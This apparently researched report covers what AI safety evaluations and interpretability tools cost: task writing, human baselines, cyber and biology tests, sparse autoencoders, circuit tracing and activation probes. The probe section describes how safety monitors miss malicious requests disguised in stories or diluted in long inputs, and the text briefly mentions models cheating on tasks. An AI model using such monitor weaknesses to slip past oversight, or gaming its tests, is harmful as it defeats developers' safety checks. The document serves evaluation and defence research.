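In R-Judge, models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. The main score gives a model credit for finding unsafe records but no direct credit for recognising safe ones. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so this program would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. A developer that can choose among such benchmarks can usually find one that makes its model look good,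 and paying for more benchmarks would give it more options.

### When partial evidence changes a decision

Defenders of evaluation accept most of these limits but reject the sceptics' conclusion. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that test results are still among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen, despite his doubts, thinks there is fairly strong evidence that today's models are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond the task when they cheat. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle in which developers test a model, fix the problems they find and test again before deciding whether to release it.

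A test can be worth its price without proving that a model is safe. Suppose a $1 million test has a 5 percent chance of revealing a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm if left unfixed. The test is worth $5 million on average if the developer fixes the flaw, and nothing if the developer releases the model unchanged.

OpenAI's cyber tests of Astra led the company to restrict the model's most advanced cyber functions. Although the tests covered only 20 browser flaws and a few expert exercises, a small part of what an attacker might try, they gave OpenAI enough evidence to act.

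The case offers less support for subsidies, because OpenAI paid for the tests itself and had committed in advance to act on the results. Outside tests have a weaker record, since Anthropic did not cite AISI's test as its reason for holding back Mythos Preview. These two cases suggest that a commitment to act on results may matter more than the size of the testing budget, but they can't establish it.

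### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement over who should pay comes down to five questions of fact.

| Question | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| How much of the cost can evaluators reuse? | If one test or tool can serve many models, common standards and shared funding save a lot. If each model needs new work, they save little. |
| Does the cost fall with practice? | If it does, a subsidy can be temporary. If evaluators must keep building harder tests at the same cost, someone has to pay permanently. |
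| Is private money enough? | If developers, customers and insurers would pay for the important tests anyway, a subsidy mostly replaces their spending. |
| Does payment bias the findings? | If evaluators go easier on the companies that pay them, developers could still provide the money, but someone else should choose the evaluator. |
| Do the findings change decisions? | If developers release the same models with the same safeguards whatever the tests find, more testing buys little, whoever pays for it. |

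## What safety evaluations cost, and why

Published prices for AI evaluations usually cover only the computing power the model uses during the test. The median Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost only $168 by this measure, though the test is demanding. People also have to decide what to test, write the tasks, find out how well humans do on them and read what the model did. This labour often costs more than the computing power, so two evaluations with similar running costs can have very different total costs.

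### Tasks and environments

The first cost is threat analysis, which means deciding which harms and abilities to test for. Evaluators rarely publish what this costs, but almost all of it is labour. Two specialists working full time for four weeks at $100 an hour would cost $32,000. A mistake at this stage can waste all later spending, because the tests will measure the wrong ability.

Writing the tasks is another cost. *SUPER* (2024), which tests whether agents can set up and run code from research projects, hired experts online at $30 to $40 an hour. It paid $6,580 for 50 solved tasks and kept 45, or about $146 per task kept. More realistic tasks take longer. According to *AgentSynth* (2025), the 175 tasks in a benchmark called TheAgentCompany took 3,000 person-hours to create, or about 17 hours each. *AgentSynth* values that labour at $2 to $25 an hour, which puts the cost of a task at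 $425 at most. At $100 an hour, which is closer to a security specialist's rate, a task would cost $1,700.

Harder tasks cost more. METR used to offer outsiders $300 for each hour that a professional would need to complete the task they submitted, so a good eight-hour task could earn $2,400. METR has since paused the scheme, but it still needs longer tasks because METR (2026) reports that models have nearly saturated even its expanded suite, so the suite can barely distinguish the strongest ones.

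The environment the model works in can be the largest expense. If four engineers worked full-time at $100 an hour for the five months that AISI spent on Zero Energy, their labour would cost about $320,000, as much as 1,900 runs at $168 each.

### Paying people to take the test

A human baseline measures how people perform on the tasks given to the model. Without one, an evaluator may know that a model solved 60 percent of the tasks but not whether those tasks would take a professional ten minutes or two days.

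METR advertises pay of $100 an hour, plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour, for people to provide baselines (*Contractor Software Engineers*). The human baseline for RE-Bench, METR's set of seven AI research tasks, consists of 71 expert attempts of up to eight hours each. If every attempt took the full eight hours, pay at these rates would total about $57,000 without bonuses and $142,000 with the largest bonus. METR's staff also have to recruit the contractors and check their work.

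Many human attempts at evaluation tasks don't produce a usable result. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's study of how long a task models can handle, contractors worked in the same environment as the AI agents while software recorded their screens and voices so that staff could check for cheating. From about 460 attempts at one group of tasks, METR kept 286 successful ones, or one for every 1.6 attempts. On longer tasks, people often succeeded less than half the time. METR thinks its pay scheme was partly responsible, because contractors could earn more by giving up early on a hard task and moving to another.

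The choice of people also changes the result. METR asked contractors to fix several problems in its own software and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. A contractor's time better indicates how long the job would take a newcomer, and an evaluator who wants an insider's time has to pay for someone with much scarcer knowledge.

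Shortening the human baseline to save money can reverse an evaluation's conclusion. When METR gave human experts and the AI agents of 2024 two hours for each RE-Bench task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours in total, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. A two-hour baseline would have cost a sixteenth as much in wages but would not have shown that the experts do better with more time.

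Human baselines also become more expensive as models improve, because the tasks get longer. Redwood Research estimates that on the longest tasks frontier models can complete half the time, a model costs roughly 3 percent as much as a person. If a person is paid $1,600 for 16 hours' work, the model would cost about $48 for the same task.

Asking people how long their work took is cheaper. METR did this for a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, according to The Decoder. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had an AI model estimate the effort. Both methods suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls the figure very uncertain. The contributors spent most of their time on failed ideas, which interviewees can easily forget and which are hard to detect from the finished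 work.

### What it costs to run the model

Once the suite exists, the running cost is

tasks × attempts × configurations × cost per attempt

A configuration is one combination of settings, such as a particular scaffold and token budget. Suppose an evaluator runs a model eight times on each of 100 tasks in each of three configurations, and pays $20 per attempt. The 2,400 attempts cost 100 × 8 × 3 × $20 = $48,000, excluding labour. A single attempt at each task in one configuration would cost $2,000.

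The cheaper version could easily miss a danger. If a model can carry out an attack in one attempt out of ten, a test with one attempt will miss it 90 percent of the time. A test with eight attempts will miss it 43 percent of the time, and it takes 22 attempts to bring that figure below 10 percent. Even rare successes matter because a real attacker can keep trying.

Repeated attempts also show how reliable a model is. On one customer-service benchmark, performance fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. The EvalEval Coalition cites this result in its April 2026 post on Hugging Face, which collects the best public figures on running costs.

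| What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models on nine benchmarks once each | About $40,000 |
| The same study with eight repeats, as an estimate | About $320,000 |
| One agent on all the tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, before discounts for reused text | Up to $2,829 |
| One agent trying to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers in PaperBench, including grading | About $9,500 |
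| A comparison of agent configurations, in which the dearest cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks | $22,000 in total |

Runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost less than $2 each on average, but costs vary widely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) examined 242 sets of runs from the leaderboard, which together cost about $46,000. On a set of software problems, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1.

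Costs vary as much among newer models. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software. Its 555 tasks cost an estimated $4.77 to run with GPT-5.6 Luna and $191 with Claude Opus 5, though the two models' scores differed by only two percentage points. A business could reasonably choose Luna, but a safety evaluator who needs to know whether Opus 5 is dangerous has to pay to run Opus 5.

Evaluators have more freedom in choosing the scaffold, but a more expensive one isn't always better. The EvalEval post compares two agents on a web-browsing benchmark. One cost $1,577 and completed 40 percent of the tasks, while the other cost $171 and completed 42 percent. The agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. The 33-fold spread in the table is better evidence that configuration alone can change the price.

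Evaluators skip some tests because they are expensive. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 29,923 runs from the leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and found that only nine of the models had results on every benchmark. Many combinations of model and scaffold had no results, which the paper attributes to cost. This is a serious gap for safety because an attacker might use an untested combination.

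Most of these benchmarks measure useful abilities, such as coding, browsing and scientific work, so the figures are only a rough guide to what safety tests cost. They show how the price varies with the model, the scaffold and the number of repeats, but leave out the cost of the dangerous materials, secure facilities and specialist staff that many safety tests need.

METR used the equivalent of about 50,000 hours on an H100, a common AI chip, to run the models for its study of long tasks, including preliminary experiments. That is about $125,000 at $2.50 an hour, the rate EvalEval uses to convert chip time into money.

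### Grading, reading and containment

Some tasks are cheap to grade because the answer is a file or password that a program can check. Others, such as those in PaperBench, need judgement. PaperBench breaks its 20 papers into 8,316 criteria, and a small AI model grades an agent's work for $66 a paper, or $1,320 in all. A stronger AI judge would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in all. Running the model under test costs roughly $8,000, about half as much.

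Expert graders can be better value than their hourly rates suggest. When METR compared people who scored fixes to its software, contractors took an average of eight minutes per attempt and maintainers three and a half, so a maintainer could charge more than twice as much per hour and still cost no more per score. Maintainers' scores were also much more consistent, with correlations of 88 to 91 percent, compared with 50 to 60 percent for contractors.

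Someone also needs to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model did, because scores alone can hide problems with the test itself. A score of zero may mean that the model lacked the ability or that a tool crashed. Errors in the test environment occurred in about 40 percent of runs on two of the leaderboard's benchmarks. The leaderboard's researchers also withdrew one scaffold after finding in the logs that it had leaked data to the agent.

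Reading every transcript would often cost more than running the model. If each of the 2,400 transcripts in the earlier example takes 20 minutes to read, a reviewer paid $100 an hour would need 800 hours and cost $80,000. Reading one in four would cost $20,000 but might miss the only attempt in which the model did something alarming.

Secure handling adds labour and delay. Evaluators need internet controls and live monitoring, like those AISI added in 2026. They also have to limit who sees the results and sometimes destroy what the model produced. AISI has described its new controls but not what they cost. A paused test also leaves staff idle and may not resume before the model's release.

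The table puts these items together for the invented suite of 100 tasks. It assumes that all labour costs $100 an hour.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis | 320 hours | $32,000 |
| Task writing | 17 hours per task | $170,000 |
| Human baselines | 1.6 attempts of four hours per task | $64,000 |
| Environment and security | 500 hours | $50,000 |
| Model runs | 2,400 attempts at $20 | $48,000 |
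| Grading | $1 per attempt | $2,400 |
| Transcript review | 20 minutes for one transcript in four | $20,000 |
| Total | | $386,400 |

Running the model accounts for only about an eighth of the total. Testing a second model would cost about $70,000, since the evaluator would pay again only for the last three items and perhaps some extra security. If the tasks took people 16 hours instead of four, the human baselines alone would cost $256,000. These figures are made up, and a real suite could look quite different, but computing power would be the main cost of the first use only if the runs were much more expensive or the tasks much simpler.

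### Cyber tests

In cyber testing, the computing bill depends heavily on how long the evaluator lets each attempt run. UK AISI found that models solved about 8 percent of its tasks only after it raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million per attempt.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* extends this to longer attacks. Seven models attempted two attacks, one on AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, and a seven-step one on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase brought a similar gain, and the next would need a billion tokens. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even the largest budget didn't show the models' full ability.

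The price of such a run is lower than the token count suggests. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, a blog post, discusses an estimate of $12,500 for each attempt by Mythos Preview. The estimate multiplies 100 million tokens by $125 per million, the price of text the model writes. Many of an agent's tokens are text it reads, which costs far less, so $12,500 is an upper limit. The post quotes a later AISI figure of roughly $85 for a run of that length with one of Anthropic's Opus models. At that price, the five runs McFadyen and colleagues used for The Last Ones would cost about $425.

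The cost of an evaluation grows with the number of tasks and attempts. At $85 per attempt, a suite of 100 tasks with five attempts at each would cost $42,500, and more if the model's prices were higher. Such costs help explain AISI's warning, reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

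Test materials can cost more than the tokens. Chris Canal of EquiStamp puts the price of one serious unpublished software flaw at $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. He told Axios that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. OpenAI avoided this expense in its V8 browser test by using flaws that were already public.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get past a model's safeguards or use it to carry out an attack, adds labour. Few organisations publish what they pay for it. Six specialists working for two weeks at $150 an hour would cost $72,000, and some of the work would need repeating whenever the developer changed the safeguards.

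### A biology trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring most virologists on questions about laboratory problems, but this didn't settle whether a model could help a beginner do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested that in a randomised trial.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks were safe substitutes for the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, and participants used harmless materials in a laboratory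 with moderate biological safeguards.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 was also compatible with no benefit or some harm.

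The result is useful evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence that AI gave no help. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that chance to 80 percent would require about 315 people in each group, four times as many as took part, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

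One of the organisers, in a personal account for METR (2026), puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, for a total of roughly 22,600 hours. That works out to $84 per hour of attendance, including staff, equipment and the laboratory. At the same rate per participant, the larger trial would cost about $7.8 million, though the true figure would be lower because many costs don't grow with the number of participants.

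Much of the expense came from the study's design. The organisers paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and two coordinators collected the samples so that the judges would not know which group each sample came from. Participants could send DNA for sequencing every day. The organisers also had to block AI tools for one group and messaging apps for both.

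The organiser argues that cost is less of a barrier than people assume. The trial cost about as much as two well-known biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. A benchmark can test new models cheaply, but models often surpass experts on it within months, after which it no longer helps rule out danger. The harder problem was finding people who could run the trial, which took a team of four more than a year.

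Most of the trial's costs were fixed, and the organiser says that adding another model to it is straightforward. But the model has to exist while the trial is running, because the participants don't stay novices. Four new frontier models appeared during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after it ended. The organiser proposes running a trial every six months alongside quicker tests of each new model. At this trial's price, two a year would cost $3.8 million.

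Computer-based studies don't require a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked for up to 13 hours on the most demanding problems, and those with AI did substantially better than those with only the internet. This result is compatible with that of the other study, which tested work at a laboratory bench rather than on a screen. An evaluator that could afford only a computer-based study would not learn whether the advantage carried over to the laboratory.

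### When a $300 limit decides the score

One mathematics benchmark shows unusually clearly how spending affects a result. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, so grading needed little human labour.

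Five models each got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four solved none. Astra's run cost roughly $20,000 in total.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Across all attempts, it spent over $220,000 and Astra solved five problems. The cheapest solutions to the three additional problems cost $363, $405 and $617, all more than the original limit allowed.

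At least 97 percent of the money went to attempts that produced no proof. All the successful attempts together would have cost less than $5,400, even if every success on the two easier problems had cost as much as the most expensive one. Nobody could have known beforehand which attempts would succeed, so the failures were part of the cost of finding out what Astra could do. The average cost per problem solved rose from about $10,000 in the benchmark run to more than $44,000 overall.

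Epoch AI doesn't treat the extra attempts as a benchmark score. It changed the budgets, the set-ups and the number of attempts without a fixed plan, so the results can't show which change helped most. But if the 68 tasks had been attacks on computer networks, a safety report based on the $300 limit would have listed two that the model could carry out and missed at least three. Even the larger sum didn't show the limit of what AI in general could do. By late October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems, many of them in a batch of proofs that OpenAI released.

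### A small expense for a developer

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of chips and energy for a frontier model's final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. If that continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The projection is two years old and leaves out staff costs, but it is a reasonable scale for comparison. The table compares some of the costs above with a $1 billion training run and an invented university grant of $500,000.

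| Evaluation | Cost | Share of training run | Share of grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on PaperBench | $9,500 | 0.001% | 2% |
| All of Epoch AI's attempts with Astra | $220,000 | 0.022% | 44% |
| The nine-benchmark study, repeated eight times | $320,000 | 0.032% | 64% |
| The biology trial | $1,900,000 | 0.19% | 380% |

A developer could pay for all four with less than a quarter of 1 percent of its training budget. The university could not afford the biology trial, and either of the two middle items would use up much of its grant before it had hired anyone.

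A developer also gets more for its money. It can run its own model for the cost of computing, while an outsider usually pays the retail price. It can spread the fixed cost of a test suite over every version of a model it trains, including those it never releases. If the tests help it release a better product, its customers will eventually cover the expense. A university has none of these advantages unless the developer gives it free access, and that access makes the university dependent on the company it is examining.

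Small evaluators can save money by running fewer attempts, using lower token budgets or choosing cheaper tests, but each of these weakens the result. OpenAI built a simpler version of PaperBench because many groups could not afford the full one. The simpler version costs about $4,200 instead of $9,500, but it doesn't run the agent's code, so it can't show whether the agent reproduced a paper's results.

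## What interpretability tools cost, and why

An interpretability tool can cost less than dinner for two or more than a year of a researcher's salary, depending on what the buyer wants to learn. The costs come from building the tool for a particular model, using it to produce explanations, and checking that the explanations are right. Monitoring live conversations adds the cost of running the tool on each one. A tool that is cheap to build can be expensive to use, so the price of one stage is a poor guide to the total.

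### Making a sparse autoencoder

A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, stands for one concept a person can recognise.

Engineers begin by running billions of tokens of text through the model and recording its activations. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) did this for Gemma 2, a family of small models whose weights Google publishes. Recording 8 billion tokens at one place in the 9-billion-parameter version took about 100 tebibytes of disk space, because each token produces roughly 3,500 numbers there.

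They then train the autoencoder to compress and rebuild the recorded activations:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Here x is the list of activations for one token, f is the longer list of features, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from f. Training adjusts the numbers in W and b, and σ sets every entry below a threshold to zero. The loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty for each feature in use, and λ sets the size of that penalty. A larger λ gives shorter explanations that leave out more of what the model was doing.

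Training one autoencoder is fairly cheap. Lieberum and colleagues needed 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's older chips to process 4,096 tokens with an autoencoder with 131,000 features. At that speed, processing 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

Next, the features need labels. Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features, although many overlap. At one minute per feature and $100 an hour, labelling them all by hand would cost $50 million. Researchers therefore use a language model, which reads passages where a feature is active and others where it isn't, then writes a short description.

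To test a feature's description, researchers show it to a model along with a shuffled set of passages and ask which ones activate the feature. They also put the autoencoder's rebuilt activations back into the original model and measure how much worse it predicts text. Neither test settles whether the autoencoder is good, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers still don't agree on a reliable measure of quality. Buyers can therefore compare the prices of these tools more easily than their quality.

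### From one autoencoder to a full set

Each autoencoder covers one place in one model, so researchers need one for every layer to follow a computation through the model, and usually several versions with different levels of sparsity. Gemma Scope (Lieberum et al.) contains more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting those versions. Building it took more than 20 percent as much computing as training GPT-3, OpenAI's flagship model of 2020, and required saving about 20 pebibytes of activations.

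GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations to train, and a fifth of that would take one H100 chip roughly 35,000 hours at typical efficiency. At $2.50 an hour, the rate used earlier for METR's chip time, the computing would cost about $87,000, excluding salaries and storage.

Storage could easily cost more than the computing. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, keeping all of Gemma Scope's activations would cost about $450,000 a month. Google owns its disks and pays less. Lieberum and colleagues found that, on Google's equipment, storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as generating them again once.

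A team that rents all its computing and storage might spend less by generating activations as it needs them than by storing them. Running 8 billion tokens through the 9-billion-parameter model takes about 80 H100-hours, or $200, while storing the activations from a single place in the model would cost $2,200 a month. The saving depends on the team knowing its training settings in advance and not having to repeat the run many times.

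Gemma Scope is now two years old, and its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To make it, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data, five times as much as for the original, and trained over a trillion parameters. Storing that much data would cost $2.2 million a month at the same assumed rental price.

Part of the increase comes from tools that span several layers. If a feature can affect every later layer, the number of connections between layers grows with the square of the model's depth, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the computing needed. McDougall and colleagues reduced this fourfold increase to about twofold by skipping calculations for inactive features, a method from OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They also began training the multi-layer tools from already trained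 single-layer ones. Even so, they built the most demanding kind, the cross-layer transcoder, only for the two smallest models.

Other developers' models have similar sets, including Qwen Scope for Alibaba's Qwen models. Using a free set can still take extra time. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested Qwen Scope with three different cut-offs for discarding unusually large activations, because the release didn't specify which one its makers had used.

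### Tracing a circuit

Circuit tracing is meant to show the steps a model takes from a question to its answer, which a list of active features doesn't show. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the trace suggested that it had first activated features for Texas.

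To produce a trace, researchers first train a transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to imitate the computation of part of the model instead of rebuilding a single set of activations. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to all later ones. Software then calculates how strongly each active feature affected the others and the answer, and draws the result as a graph.

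The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cut the number of connections about 500-fold by removing those with little influence on the answer. That still left tens of thousands, so an analyst had to find features with related meanings and group them by hand.

The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so the analyst has to test the graph on the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California in their place, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, but not that the graph contained every step.

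The table shows how much compute several groups needed to train such tools. It prices all chips at $2.50 an hour, which is probably too high for an A100 and too low for an H200 or B200.

| Tool | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.50 |
|---|---|---|
| One sparse autoencoder on a language model (*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)) | 24 (A100) | $60 |
| Cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B (*CLT-Forge* (2026)) | 136 (H100) | $340 |
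| Cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, as an estimate (Ameisen and colleagues) | 210 (H100) | $525 |
| Transcoders for a study of how models decide to use tools, including debugging (*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026)) | 800 (B200) | $2,000 |
| Cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B, as an estimate (Ameisen and colleagues) | 3,844 (H100) | $9,610 |

These prices are low enough for a university, but most of them cover a single successful run, so a budget based on them can be far too small for a whole project. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), training a transcoder for one layer took about three hours on an H200, but the runs and searches for good settings on one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 hours. Including the rest of the training and the tests, the project used roughly 900 to 1,000 hours and at least 50,000 requests to a Claude model that judged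 the results.

Labour costs more than computing once analysts start using the tool. In March 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If an attempt takes three hours at $100 an hour, it costs $300. If one in four attempts succeeds, each success costs an average of $1,200. The labour for 32 attempts would cost as much as the computing for the Gemma 2 9B transcoder.

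The one-in-four figure is a rough judgement by Lindsey and colleagues, who say that even their "satisfying" results captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The prompts were also tiny compared with those in a safety evaluation, where an agent may write thousands of words of reasoning. Multiplying $1,200 by the number of prompts in an audit therefore wouldn't give a reliable estimate of the cost of understanding the model.

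Language models can now do some of the grouping. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model group the features in graphs for 100 questions like the one about Dallas, and it found the intermediate step in 97. The researchers already knew what that step should be. A plausible but wrong label is harder to catch when an analyst is looking for an unknown motive, so people still need to check the labels.

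### What a probe saves

A developer that only wants to know whether a user is planning a cyberattack can train a probe, such as the activation classifier described earlier, without mapping the model. Having a second language model read every conversation instead could double the cost of serving users if that model is about as capable as the one it monitors.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared probes trained on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini models asked to classify the same requests. The probes cost over 10,000 times less to run.

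The table shows how well some of the monitors did. The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since almost all real requests are harmless.

| Monitor | Overall error | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms on short ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 0.2% |
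| Probe trained on long requests | 2.38% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 0.6% |
| Probe the team selected | 2.64% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 0.7% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 1.1% |

The best probes came close to the two stronger language models overall and beat the weakest. The differences at the top are small and highly uncertain, so the exact order matters little. But the selected probe missed twice as many malicious requests hidden in stories as Flash did. For a developer worried about determined attackers, that is a major drawback of using cheap probes for monitoring.

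The simplest probe failed on long requests because it averaged its score over every token. One malicious instruction among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code barely changes the average. Training on long requests would fix this but is 22 times as expensive, mainly because the activations don't fit in the chips' memory. The selected probe avoids that expense by averaging over ten tokens at a time and using the highest average.

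Kramár and colleagues got their best results by having a probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model. With Flash as the language model, this combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the running cost. Google has since used probes in products that run on Gemini.

Kramár and colleagues cite two Anthropic studies that also found probes promising and cost-effective (Cunningham, Peng et al., 2025; Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026). A design from the first study, which tracks a moving average of the probe's score, did less well on Google's data. It caught over 98 percent of long attacks but raised a false alarm on 14 percent of long ordinary requests. Anthropic's and Google's models and traffic differ, so this mainly shows that companies need to test a probe wherever they plan to use it.

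A probe that is cheap to run can still require expensive human work. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled some of Google's examples, and false alarms add further costs if people have to review them. The selected probe would wrongly flag about 7,000 out of a million short, ordinary requests. Reviewing them would cost $35,000 at three minutes each and $100 an hour. Passing uncertain cases to a language model first would avoid much of that cost.

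A probe can detect only what its makers trained it to detect, so a developer that wants to discover an unexpected goal or an unknown way of reasoning still has to consider the more expensive tools, despite doubts about how much they reveal.

### Access to weights, and sharing the equipment

Almost everything described so far requires access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. With the weights, a researcher can run the model, record the activity at any layer, and change that activity to see whether the answer changes. Astra's customers get only the text of its answers, so outside interpretability research concentrates on open-weights models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen.

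A developer could give outsiders activations without handing over the weights by running their experiments on its own computers, though it would see what they were investigating. It would have to supply a great deal of data to someone training an autoencoder. Testing a finished tool needs far less data, so developers could support testing more easily.

Sharing machines makes work on open-weights models much cheaper. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research facility, runs large models on shared computers and lets researchers read and change the models' activations remotely. Suppose ten university teams each need a machine with eight H100s for a tenth of the month. If each rents one for the full month at $2.50 per chip-hour, they pay $146,000 in total. One shared machine costs $14,600, plus the staff who run it. Teams that can rent by the hour would save less by sharing, but if they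 didn't share, each would still have to set up the model and the software.

Finished tools are worth sharing too. The transcoders in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* took 800 hours on high-end chips, but anyone who downloads them can repeat the study's other experiments on a single workstation GPU. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing circuits in open-weights models and a website, run by the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, where people can explore the graphs. A student can therefore try circuit tracing without paying to build the tools.

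Sharing does little to reduce the hours an analyst spends on each new prompt. It also doesn't help with models whose weights are private, including the frontier models evaluators most want to examine.

### Small stand-ins for private models

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments require developers to publish a small "analog" of each private frontier model within three months of the model's release. The analog would have between 0.5 and 5 percent as many parameters as the full model. The developer would train it on the same data, then teach it to imitate the full model's answers. Outside researchers could look for problems and develop tools on the analog, and the developer could apply what they learned to the original.

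Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the analog from scratch | 5,700 | $70,053 |
| Teaching it to imitate the frontier model | 1,000 | $12,290 |
| Safety training | 700 | $8,603 |
| Hosting and downloads for three years | – | $1,813 |

The estimate uses Amazon's list price of about $12.29 per GPU-hour, so a large developer would pay much less for the same computing. But 5,700 GPU-hours looks far too few to train the analog. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so at typical efficiency on H100s, 5,700 hours would cover only about 215 billion tokens for a model of this size. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion. Training an analog on that much data would take roughly 400,000 hours and cost about $1 million at $2.50 an hour, or $4.9 million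 at Amazon's price.

The developer could use less data and rely more on imitation, but the analog would then fail the proposal's requirement of identical training data. Even $4.9 million is only about half a percent of a $1 billion training run, so cost isn't a strong objection. Whether findings from the analog apply to the original matters more.

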